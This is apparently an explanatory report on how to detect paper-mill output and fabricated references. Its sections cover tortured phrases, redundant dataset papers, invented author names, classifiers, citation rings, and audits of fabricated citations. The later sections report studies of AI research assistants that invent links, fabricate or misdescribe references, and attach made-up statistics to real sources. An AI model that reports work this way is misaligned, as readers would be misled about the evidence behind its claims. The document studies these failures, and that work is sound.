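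The matching sometimes goes wrong. Clausse and colleagues compared the screener with a new program that searches the text of each article directly. In the first 200 results they checked, both methods correctly found a tortured phrase in 100 papers. Another 48 were false alarms caused by faults in the database's indexing and the screener's queries. The new program missed the remaining 52, partly because it ignored figures, tables and references. A paper that discusses tortured phrases will also match the list, and *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) predicts that this will happen to it.

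The list contains only phrases that somebody has already noticed. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, used language models to look for new ones by testing how predictable each word was in its context. Their best method found 87% of the tortured phrases in their test data, but 39% of the phrases it flagged were not tortured, so experts still have to approve each addition to the list.

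Tortured phrases prove that somebody copied and disguised text. Researchers usually take them as a sign of a paper mill too, though a lone plagiarist can use the same paraphrasing software. They are useful to an assistant because publishers are slow to act on them. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) reports that by early 2025 the screener had flagged more than 18,000 articles with at least five different tortured phrases each, and publishers had retracted only 2,900 of them. An assistant that relied on retraction notices would have missed about five out of six. Some publishers are still retracting such papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (October 2026) reported that IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 conference papers, including one that called smart grids and smart homes "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes".

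The phrases are not a sign of chatbot use. Retraction Watch describes a retraction notice that the publisher Sage had to correct after apparently mistaking them for one. The retracted article, which contained the phrase "cardiovascular breakdown", dated from February 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Chatbots paraphrase far more fluently than the older software, so newer plagiarised papers will probably contain fewer such phrases.

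### Formulaic papers from public datasets

Mass-produced papers may also contain real data and clean prose. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) publishes health data that anyone can download without registering. Someone can pick one exposure, such as a diet score, and one disease, test whether the two are associated, and write up the result from a template.

Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, looked for NHANES papers that repeated each other. They matched exposures and outcomes in the titles of papers published between January 2021 and July 2025, then read the titles and abstracts of the matches. They counted 411 redundant papers, which covered only 156 different pairings of exposure and outcome. Six papers in one year reported on the link between a measure of oxidative balance and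 chronic kidney disease. The number of redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers doubled.

To test whether publishers' software would catch such papers, the team had chatbots rewrite three of them with slightly altered numbers. Each rewrite took about two hours. In a leading plagiarism checker, no single source matched more than 5% of any rewritten text, the usual threshold for concern. The rewritten papers also contained no tortured phrases.

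A repeated analysis can be correct and done in good faith. Maupin and colleagues suggest that some authors use AI to enter an unfamiliar field and do not know that others have published the same analysis. Several groups may also have submitted at about the same time. But an assistant might wrongly count six papers that analyse the same survey as six independent confirmations.

Repetitive papers can also get more attention than better work. The team found three papers that used NHANES to link low vitamin D to depression. A more careful analysis of the same survey adjusted for diet quality and access to food, and the link disappeared. The three simple papers had 30 citations between them, while the careful one had two. An assistant should group papers by dataset before counting them and check which ones adjusted for the obvious alternative explanations.

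### Venue mismatch

In August 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted a paper about a machine learning model for diagnosing cancer. It had appeared in *Evidence-Based Complementary and Alternative Medicine*, an odd journal for that topic. The retraction notice, *Retracted* (2023), lists six signs of manipulation, beginning with "discrepancies in scope", but specifies only that Hindawi found at least one.

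An assistant can test for a mismatch between a paper and its journal by using embedding similarity, which Scholar QA uses to match questions with passages. It would compare the paper's abstract with the journal's scope statement or with the abstracts of the journal's earlier articles. A low score means the paper differs in subject or vocabulary from what the journal usually prints.

Interdisciplinary work gets low scores for the same reason. If a statistician publishes a new method in a cardiology journal, most of the paper's vocabulary will be unusual for that journal, even though the editors may have welcomed the paper. Comparing it with the journal's few most similar articles, instead of the average article, would prevent some of these false alarms. An assistant could also score subject and method separately. The statistician's paper shares its subject with the cardiology journal, whereas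 a study of chatbot honesty in a poultry science journal shares neither subject nor method with the journal's other articles.

Checking whether a paper's topic fits its journal is useless for journals that cover nearly every subject. Three such journals, *Scientific Reports*, *Nature Communications* and *PLoS ONE*, published about 17% of the papers in Holzwarth and colleagues' collection. In other journals, a mismatch may mean that the editors lacked reviewers who understood the paper. That is a reason to read the paper more closely, but not enough to drop it.

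### Invented authors

Language models asked to make up a scientist tend to reuse a few names. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, tested versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini with 30 requests for a fictional expert. One Claude model from 2025 used Elena Vasquez in 66% of its replies, and often paired her with a Marcus Chen when asked for two people. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93% of its replies.

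The same names appear on papers. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a repository where anyone with a free account can upload a document and get a DOI, for two journal titles that they had seen alongside invented authors. They found 1,661 records. Six were real papers from a journal with a similar name, and the other 1,655 failed three checks:

- The journal did not exist. It had no ISSN, no publisher and no entry in Crossref, a large registry of scholarly DOIs.
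- The publication date was false. The records claimed years from 2020 to 2023, but the registry's own timestamps, which uploaders cannot alter, showed that 99% of the DOIs dated from March or April 2026.
- The record did not link to a publisher's version of the paper, as the records of genuine journal articles on Zenodo normally do.

Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author name in the set, but it appeared on only 77 papers, less than 5% of the total. Searching for that name would have missed nearly all the other fakes, while the three checks caught every one. The checks also avoid wrongly flagging real people named Elena Vasquez or Marcus Chen. Brzozowski and Chung treated an author as invented only if they could find nobody with that name working in the stated field at the stated institution.

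The names will probably become less useful as evidence. The Claude models from 2026 used Elena Vasquez in 6% to 23% of their replies. Brzozowski also told Maiberg, for *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026), that it might soon be impossible to tell from the names which model wrote a text, because companies now train new models on web data that includes pages with those names.

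As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar, the database behind Asta, contained none of the 1,655 records, but it did contain two other papers by an "Elara Voss", the name GPT uses most often. An assistant that searches more widely could compare each paper's claimed publication date with the date its DOI was registered. A gap alone doesn't prove fraud, because publishers also register DOIs for old articles when they digitise their archives.

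### Screening cancer research for paper-mill output

A classifier can learn what paper-mill products have in common instead of looking for one sign. In January 2026, a team that included Jennifer Byrne, the research-integrity investigator quoted earlier, used one to screen 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87% (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*).

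The team collected the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database attributes to paper mills, and of an equal number of presumably genuine papers. They set some of both aside for testing and trained the classifier, a small language model called BERT, on the rest. BERT scores how closely each sentence resembles paper-mill text and flags the paper if the average is high enough. Mills reuse templates in which only the gene or the type of cancer changes, so their abstracts often resemble each other.

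The team tested the classifier on the papers it had set aside and on a separate set of suspected mill papers that image-integrity experts had collected:

| Test set | Mill papers flagged | Genuine papers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) |
| Image-integrity experts | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) |

Scancar and colleagues calculate that if 10% of cancer papers really came from mills, about 30% of the flags would be wrong. The observed share of flagged papers makes it possible to drop that assumption. If $p$ is the true share of mill papers, $s$ the share of them that the classifier flags and $f$ the share of genuine papers that it wrongly flags, then

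$$0.0987 = s\,p + f\,(1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{0.0987 - f}{s - f}.$$

With the error rates from the Retraction Watch test, $p$ is 6.7% and about 59% of the flags are right. With the error rates from the experts' set, $p$ is 10.4% and about 92% of the flags are right.

Both answers depend on the genuine papers in the tests being typical, which they were not. To avoid including undetected mill papers, the team chose its genuine examples from four elite journals, from Nordic institutions and from the most cited Taiwanese research. Only 5% of the genuine papers in the training data came from Chinese institutions, and all of those were in the elite journals. The tests therefore show little about how often the classifier flags a genuine, ordinary paper from a Chinese hospital. This matters because the classifier flagged 36% of cancer papers from China and 2% of those from the United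 States.

The mill papers that the classifier missed are weak evidence about whether it is biased against Chinese writing. Chinese first authors wrote 90% of them, compared with 47% of all the test papers, and Scancar and colleagues take some reassurance from this that the classifier does not seem to flag Chinese writing indiscriminately. But half of the test papers were genuine and few of those can have had Chinese first authors, so roughly nine in ten of the mill papers must have had them. The 90% figure therefore reflects the make-up of the mill papers.

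Better support comes from 873 papers in which earlier studies had found wrong or unverifiable cell lines or gene sequences. The classifier flagged 72% of them, although it had no information about those errors. Some flags may still be due to the papers' topics. *The landscape of biomedical research* includes a map of biomedical abstracts on which retracted papers cluster in a few areas, such as microRNA and marker genes in cancer. Honest researchers work in those areas too.

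The classifier flags a paper when its title and abstract resemble those of retracted paper-mill papers. It does not use the data, images or methods. Three journals already use it on new submissions, but their editors never reject a paper because of the flag alone. An assistant could follow the same rule and check the paper's cell lines, images and references before rejecting it.

### How fast are paper mills growing?

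Richardson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling about every 1.5 years, while the whole scientific literature took about 15 years to double. Early counts of papers with tortured phrases grew at a similar pace. CNRS News reports 416 papers with at least two such phrases in 2018 and more than 1,500 in 2021, so the number doubled about every 1.6 years.

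In the cancer literature, the share of papers the classifier flagged rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor (average citations per recent article), the share passed 10% in 2022. The actual rise may have been less steep, because most of the retracted papers used for training dated from 2013 to 2023 and the classifier may miss older templates.

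Conference proceedings have the same problem. Yagmur Ozturk and three colleagues looked for paper mills' advertisements for papers in IEEE proceedings. They recorded nearly 4,000, though Ozturk told Berroir (2026), in *« Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés »*, that they had expected about a hundred.

The number of flagged cancer papers levelled off after 2022. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible explanations: publishers may have begun to stop the paper mills, PubMed may not yet list all recent papers, or the mills may have switched to new templates written with AI. If the last explanation is right, classifiers trained on older retractions will miss a growing share of what the mills produce.

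## What do a paper's references reveal?

Paper mills can change their templates, but their papers still have to cite something. An assistant can look up each cited work to check whether it exists and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. A database with millions of reference lists can also show which authors and journals receive suspiciously many citations.

### Padding, self-citation and citation rings

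In a citation network, each paper is a point and each reference is an arrow from the citing paper to the cited one. Citation padding appears as arrows to papers outside the citing paper's subject. An irrigation paper mostly cites works on soil, crops or water, and many of those works cite each other. The eight face-recognition articles in the earlier example would be in a distant part of the network, with no other link to irrigation research. If one person wrote all eight, that person may be a reviewer who demanded the citations, so padding isn't always the authors' idea.

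A tool finds excessive self-citation by grouping papers by author or journal and calculating what share of each group's references point back to that group. Someone who has studied one genus of beetle for twenty years has few other people to cite, so the fair comparison is with researchers in equally small fields.

A citation ring is a group of authors or journals that cite each other to raise their citation counts. A tool can look for one by comparing the citations between two journals with the number expected if everyone in the field spread their references in the same way:

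$$\text{expected citations from A to B} = \frac{\text{references in A} \times \text{citations of B}}{\text{all citations in the field}}$$

Suppose journal A prints 2,000 references in a year, and journal B receives 500 of the field's million citations. A should then cite B about once. If A cites B 150 times and B cites A just as heavily, they may have agreed to trade citations. The pattern is more suspicious if most of the citations go to articles from the previous two years, because only those count towards the standard impact factor. Journals in the same narrow specialty also cite each other heavily, so the expected number should be calculated from citations within that specialty. Larger rings can avoid direct exchanges, with A citing B, B citing C and C citing A. To find those, a tool has to search for groups of journals with unusually many citations among them.

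An assistant that reads a single paper cannot detect a citation ring, because each reference may look normal on its own. The maintainers of a database such as Semantic Scholar could run the comparison for every journal and attach the result to that journal's record.

Reference lists can also contain padding that benefits nobody. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) describes AI-written surveys that miss influential works and cite less relevant or obscure ones too often.

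### Does the cited work support the sentence?

A tool can test a reference by comparing the citing sentence with the cited work. A cross-encoder, the kind of model that Scholar QA uses to rank passages, can score each passage of the work for relevance to the sentence. If even the highest score is low, the reference may be padding. A language model can then classify the highest-scoring passages as supporting the sentence, contradicting it or not addressing it.

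Some legitimate references score low on relevance. For example, a medical paper may cite a statistics article for its method even though the two share little vocabulary. Padding can also score high when the citing sentence is vague, because almost any engineering paper supports the remark that technology is advancing. In such cases, the number of references cited for the remark and whether they share an author are better evidence of padding than relevance is.

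Papers commonly cite sources that don't support their claims. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, cite a meta-analysis of medical publications in which almost 17% of statements attributed to a source were inaccurate. About half of those had major errors, such as a source that did not support the claim at all. At that rate, a paper with 50 references would contain about four serious errors, so an assistant that rejected every paper with a serious citation error could cite very few papers.

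The high base rate makes automatic checking more useful here than it was for predatory venues. Suppose that 8.5% of references have a major error, and that a checker catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. About 63% of its flags would be right. The checker's figures are only illustrative. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reliable methods for this problem are still under development. Until they exist, an assistant should open the original study before repeating what another paper reports about it.

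### Two counts of fabricated references

Whether a cited work exists is an easier question, and two research groups have tried to answer it for millions of papers.

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers, mainly in social science and law) and PubMed Central (a free archive of biomedical journal articles). A program searched for each reference's title in two large publication databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to websites and other non-academic items and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. The team searched for these in Google Scholar.

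Some real works remained unmatched even then, for instance because no database lists them, so the team did not classify any individual reference as fabricated. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until chatbots arrived in late 2022, and the team attributed the rise above that level to fabrication by language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% on PubMed Central. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

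Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published the other count in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covers the open-access part of PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) explains that the team kept only references with a PubMed identifier, the number the PubMed database gives each article. That left 97.1 million of 125.6 million references.

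CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a program then looked up the article behind each identifier and compared it with the reference. Mismatches went through several filters, and the program searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if none of the four had the title, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under another identifier.

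The team found 4,046 fabricated references spread across 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, when one paper in 277 had at least one.

### Why the two rates differ about 24-fold

The papers in the *Lancet* audit average 51 references each, so 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers is about 0.011% of all references. Zhao and colleagues' figure for the same archive is 0.27%, about 24 times as high, even though it is for an earlier month.

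| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| References examined | All that appear to be academic | Only those with a PubMed identifier |
| What counts as fabricated | The rise in unmatched titles since chatbots appeared | Each title that is missing from four databases |
| Rate on PubMed Central | 0.27% of references (August 2025) | About 0.011% of references (early 2026) |

The identifier requirement probably explains most of the difference. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the *Lancet* audit only if it carried another article's identifier. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suspects that publishers' or PubMed Central's matching software attached many of those identifiers by mistake. The same reader found a materials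 science article, outside the audit's scope, with at least nine fabricated references. One reference listed "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors, and none of the nine DOIs resolved.

The audit left out 22.7% of the references. For the overall rate to reach 0.27%, the share of fabricated references among those would have to be

$$\frac{0.27\% - 0.011\%}{0.227} \approx 1.1\%.$$

That is plausible, because most fabricated references should be in this group. But nobody has measured it, and the group also contains books, reports and articles from fields that PubMed doesn't cover.

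The *Lancet* figure is therefore close to a minimum. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that 91% of the references the system classified as fabricated in a validation check really were, but that the team did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed.

Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high, because anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022 would add to it. If authors now cite more reports, or more papers that are too new for the databases, Zhao and colleagues count the increase as fabrication. They also lower the figure by accepting any reference with a real title, even if the listed authors are invented, and any title that Google Scholar shows in the reference lists of several papers. The true rate on PubMed Central is probably nearer to 0.27% than to 0.011%,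 but the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

Both counts also reflect older chatbots. A biomedical paper typically appears 100 to 200 days after submission, so papers published in early 2026 were mostly written in 2025. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever invented references. New papers may soon contain fewer invented references, but the existing ones will remain in the literature.

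### Conference papers and surveys

Most counts of fabricated references at computer science conferences come from lists of suspicious or confirmed cases. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) cites a report by GPTZero, which makes AI-text detectors, of 100 fabricated references in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers of ACL 2026, a language processing conference, found references to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks. Nature (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer science conferences, in which the share with at least one possibly fabricated reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

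These numbers depend heavily on how carefully somebody checks the candidates. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined papers on computing education and found 464 candidates. Manual checking, which counted a reference only if some of its details were verifiably false, confirmed only 30, in 14 papers. Zhao and colleagues' method would have accepted one of the confirmed cases, which had a real title and the correct venue but got every author wrong.

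In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) audited 5,514 references in 50 surveys of AI research published between September 2024 and January 2026. The 17% failure rate is far above the other rates, but it is not an estimate of how many references chatbots invented, because a reference that a program fails to trace may still be real. In Zhao and colleagues' study, cleaning and better title extraction cut the number of unmatched references by more than two-thirds. The surveys İlter audited also all date from after ChatGPT's release, so they provide no earlier failure rate to subtract.

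### Checking references automatically

Badalova and Mayr tested five free reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had identified 33 of the references as problematic by hand, including some real works with wrong details.

| Tool | Problematic references found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
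| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the sound ones. If it performed the same way on PubMed Central, where perhaps 0.27% of references are fabricated, only about 0.5% of the references it flagged would be fabricated. Many of the errors came from extracting references from PDFs and from gaps in the databases. An assistant can avoid some of these errors by using the structured reference data that publishers deposit and by checking the cited journal's table of contents before calling a reference fabricated.

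A search result with the right title doesn't prove that a work exists. Google Scholar creates an entry marked "[CITATION]" for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) investigated one such entry, for a work attributed to two real researchers who never wrote it. Papers dated 2019 and 2021 cited it, so a chatbot was probably not the original source. Zhao and colleagues found that entries of this kind have multiplied since 2024. An assistant should accept a work as real only if it finds the text or a record from the publisher.

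### What to conclude from one fabricated reference

A fabricated reference leaves the sentence it was meant to support without evidence. What it implies about the rest of the paper depends on how it got there.

In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. Most of its dozen or so references appear in no public database. According to *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), the authors said they had given Microsoft Copilot the PubMed identifiers of their sources, asked it to format the references and never checked the result. If so, they had started from real articles. *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026) reports a similar case, in which Topaz used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked all the references, but a journal editor still found one that the chatbot had made up.

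Other cases are harder to excuse. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz's team checked were fabricated. Each fitted the narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. The team also found two authors who published 11 papers in one surgical journal in a single year. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. The team considers that pattern consistent with a paper mill.

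Such clusters are the exception. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and Zhao and colleagues also found them spread thinly over many papers. Good journals publish them too. In their PubMed Central sample, the rate was markedly higher in the least influential tenth of journals and markedly lower in the most influential tenth, but no other tenth stood out.

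The best evidence that fabricated references accompany other faults comes from arXiv, whose moderators do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. This 4.5 can serve as a rough likelihood ratio. If 10% of manuscripts deserve rejection, the odds are 1 to 9, and one fabricated reference raises them to 4.5 to 9, or a probability of 33%. A few manuscripts with many fabricated references may have inflated the ratio, and moderators also reject papers for reasons unrelated to their results. Even so, one fabricated reference seems to be moderate evidence of a poor paper, though far from proof.

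Editors disagree about how journals should respond to fabricated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two medical journals, argued in a commentary on the audit that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it. Resnik told Retraction Watch that the response should depend on the role of the reference, and Topaz prefers a correction when one or two incidental references are fabricated. Some commenters agreed with Bauchner and Rivara, and one argued that such authors have clearly not read what they cite.

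If a paper cites a fabricated reference, an assistant should distrust its account of the literature. The assistant should check the other references and avoid repeating claims that the paper attributes to others. But a clinical trial's measurements don't depend on a reference in its introduction, so the trial may still be sound.

A review article's references are its data. Resnik and Hosseini imagine a review that finds a drug's side effect in five of 100 articles, but those five articles don't exist. The side effect therefore has no support, and they argue that authors who never checked their AI tool's output could be guilty of research misconduct. Fabricated references are also more common in reviews. The *Lancet* audit found 16.7 per 10,000 reviews, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other papers, though reviews' longer reference lists may explain some of the difference.

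An assistant has to do this checking itself, because journals rarely do. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into PubMed Central, and 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published version. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the *Lancet* audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

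### Why citation counts become a weaker sign of quality

Citing a work used to take some effort, since an author had to find it and, ideally, read it. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis argues that a long reference list is no longer credible evidence of effort or understanding now that AI can produce one with almost no effort. Citation counts add up these references, so they lose value too.

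Suppose that 60% of good papers and 10% of weak ones reach 50 citations on merit. Reaching 50 then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of a good paper. Now suppose that padding lifts a fifth of the remaining papers, good and weak alike, over the same line:

$$\frac{0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.20}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.68}{0.28} \approx 2.4$$

The ratio falls from 6 to 2.4 even though the padding references are chosen without regard to quality. A citation ring that promotes mainly weak papers would lower it further.

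Chatbots are also biased in what they cite, favouring papers that are already highly cited. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 274,000 references that GPT-4o generated from memory. Only 40–50% of them existed, and about 90% of the real ones were among the most cited tenth of papers in their field. Zhao and colleagues found a similar tendency in published papers with fabricated references, where the real references went disproportionately to authors who were already prolific and highly cited.

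When a chatbot suggests a paper because it is famous and someone cites it, the citation count rises without anyone having judged the paper again. A thousand citations may then reflect far fewer independent judgements than they once did. For an assistant, a few citing papers that tested or reused a result are better evidence than a high citation count.

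## How often do AI research assistants recommend wrong or retracted papers?

An assistant's report can have the same faults as the papers it draws on. Its citations can go wrong in five ways:

- The source does not exist.
- The source exists, but the citation gives the wrong authors, year or journal.
- The source is real but does not support the claim.
- The source is retracted or discredited.
- Each source is sound, but the selection is skewed, for instance towards famous papers.

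A test for one of these faults usually misses the others. For example, a retracted paper has a working link and a correct list of authors, and it may fully support the claim the assistant takes from it.

### Links to pages that never existed

Assistants often cite a source by its web address, which a program can check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* examines more than 23,000 links from ten commercial systems' answers to a set of research questions. It counts a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, has a copy of the page, and as invented if it doesn't.

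Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 3.0% invented links, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode did worst, with 13.3%. Deep research agents plan, search and read in many steps before writing a long report. The two agents tested had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. The combined rate mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its links, less than six of the eight simpler systems, so research in many steps doesn't necessarily lead to more invented links.

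The same team tested three models on questions from 32 academic and professional fields. Dead links, both stale and invented, made up 4.2% of all links from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% from GPT-5.1 and 9.4% from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in health care.

When an assistant invents a link, the paper it cites may still be real. The archive lacks many real pages, so some of the links that the team counted as invented probably worked once.

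### Real papers with wrong details

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 real papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Each model received a paper's title and one or two of its authors' names, and had to produce a complete BibTeX reference using web search if it chose. The models got 83.6% of individual fields right, such as the year or the journal, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field.

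The errors clearly cluster. Each reference had about eight fields to score, so if the errors were independent, only

$$0.836^{8} \approx 24\%$$

of the references would be fully correct. Rao and Callison-Burch found that author, title and venue often went wrong together, because the model had described a different paper. In other references, a single field was wrong, such as a page number.

Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited older ones, so the models relied heavily on memory although they could search. Slow search engines may also have contributed. GPT-5 got 59.7% of fields right for AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026, even though both years came after its training data ended.

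A wrong DOI is more serious than a wrong page number because it can send the reader to another paper. It can also make an automatic retraction check fail, since the program would look up the wrong article.

Free chatbots did much worse in an earlier test. In *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five of them the abstracts of 40 articles from leading medical journals and asked for ten references related to each. Of the 2,000 references, 47.8% failed every check, meaning that no DOI, PubMed number or Google Scholar link matched and the original article did not cite the work. The failure rate ranged from 11.2% for Grok to 78.5% for Gemini. These figures include both invented papers and real ones whose identifiers were all wrong.

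The researchers had also told each chatbot to confirm the identifiers, and the figures describe the references after that step, so asking a chatbot to check its own work is a poor safeguard. The rates are probably out of date because the chatbots were free versions from 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Sources that do not support the claim

A citation can have a working link and correct details and still be useless as evidence. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with citations. For each citation, a program tested whether the link opened. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for six of the models:

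| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right subject would therefore think the report is better than it is. Some newer models did worse than their predecessors, with GPT-5.4 behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 behind Claude Opus 4.5.

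The scoring was harsh, so the last column may be too low. The judging model marked a claim as unsupported whenever it was uncertain. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the assistant had not meant to attribute to that source. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the verdicts. In the meta-analysis of human-written medical papers mentioned earlier, almost 17% of the statements attributed to a source were inaccurate. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model here, had 23% unsupported claims, though the two figures come from different methods.

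Citations became less reliable when models could search more. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two of the models could use their tools, which included web search. With a limit of two uses, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, the figures fell to 17% and 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they combine too many pages. A long search may also lead a model to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

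### Which part of the system makes the mistake?

A deep research system often consists of several agents, each a language model with its own job. Typically, a searcher summarizes the pages it finds, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared each agent's sentences with the material it had received, which let them separate the agent's own mistakes from those it had passed on.

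In a test of three open-source systems, cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in the final reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in those from MS-Agent and 7.1% in those from TrajectoryKit.

In AI-Q, 3.8% of the excerpts that the searcher took from a single page contained mistakes. Among sampled sentences, 70.8% of those in the researcher's notes had mistakes, compared with 30.9% of the orchestrator's. Even so, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports started with the orchestrator. Many of the researcher's bad sentences presumably never made it into a report. The method also traces each error back from the final report and stops at the first agent it finds at fault, so a mistake by the orchestrator can hide an earlier one.

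About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors concerned only the citation. In these cases, the orchestrator had material supporting the sentence but left out a citation or used material that had none. The other 30% were claims that its material did not fully support. In reports by TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims. A typical one was a precise, made-up statistic attached to a real source.

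When an assistant scores low for citation support, an unsupported claim may still be true, and the reader only has to find the right source, or it may have no basis.

Hirsch and colleagues also tried two simple fixes on AI-Q. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original excerpts, and the other instructed the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of supported sentences from about 64.5% to just under 70%. Each figure has a standard error of three to four percentage points, so the gain could partly be chance. A language model judged the support for each sentence, and its verdicts matched human annotators' on 76% of 50 sentences.

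### Nine free tools and 15 retracted papers

None of these tests would catch a retracted paper. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), tested for that directly between June and September 2025. They chose the ten most cited retracted papers and five that journals had retracted shortly before 23 May 2025. They put five requests to each of nine free tools:

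1. Give an overview of publications on the paper's topic.
2. List relevant articles on that topic.
3. Summarise the paper.
4. Is the paper retracted?
5. Why is it retracted?

The researchers made each request twice. In the table, "all correct" means that a tool handled all five requests correctly for a paper, and "recommended without warning" means that it included the retracted paper in its answers to the first two requests without mentioning the retraction. The last column shows how often repeating a request changed the score.

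| Tool | All correct (of 15 papers) | Recommended without warning (of 15) | Score changed on repeat (of 75 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
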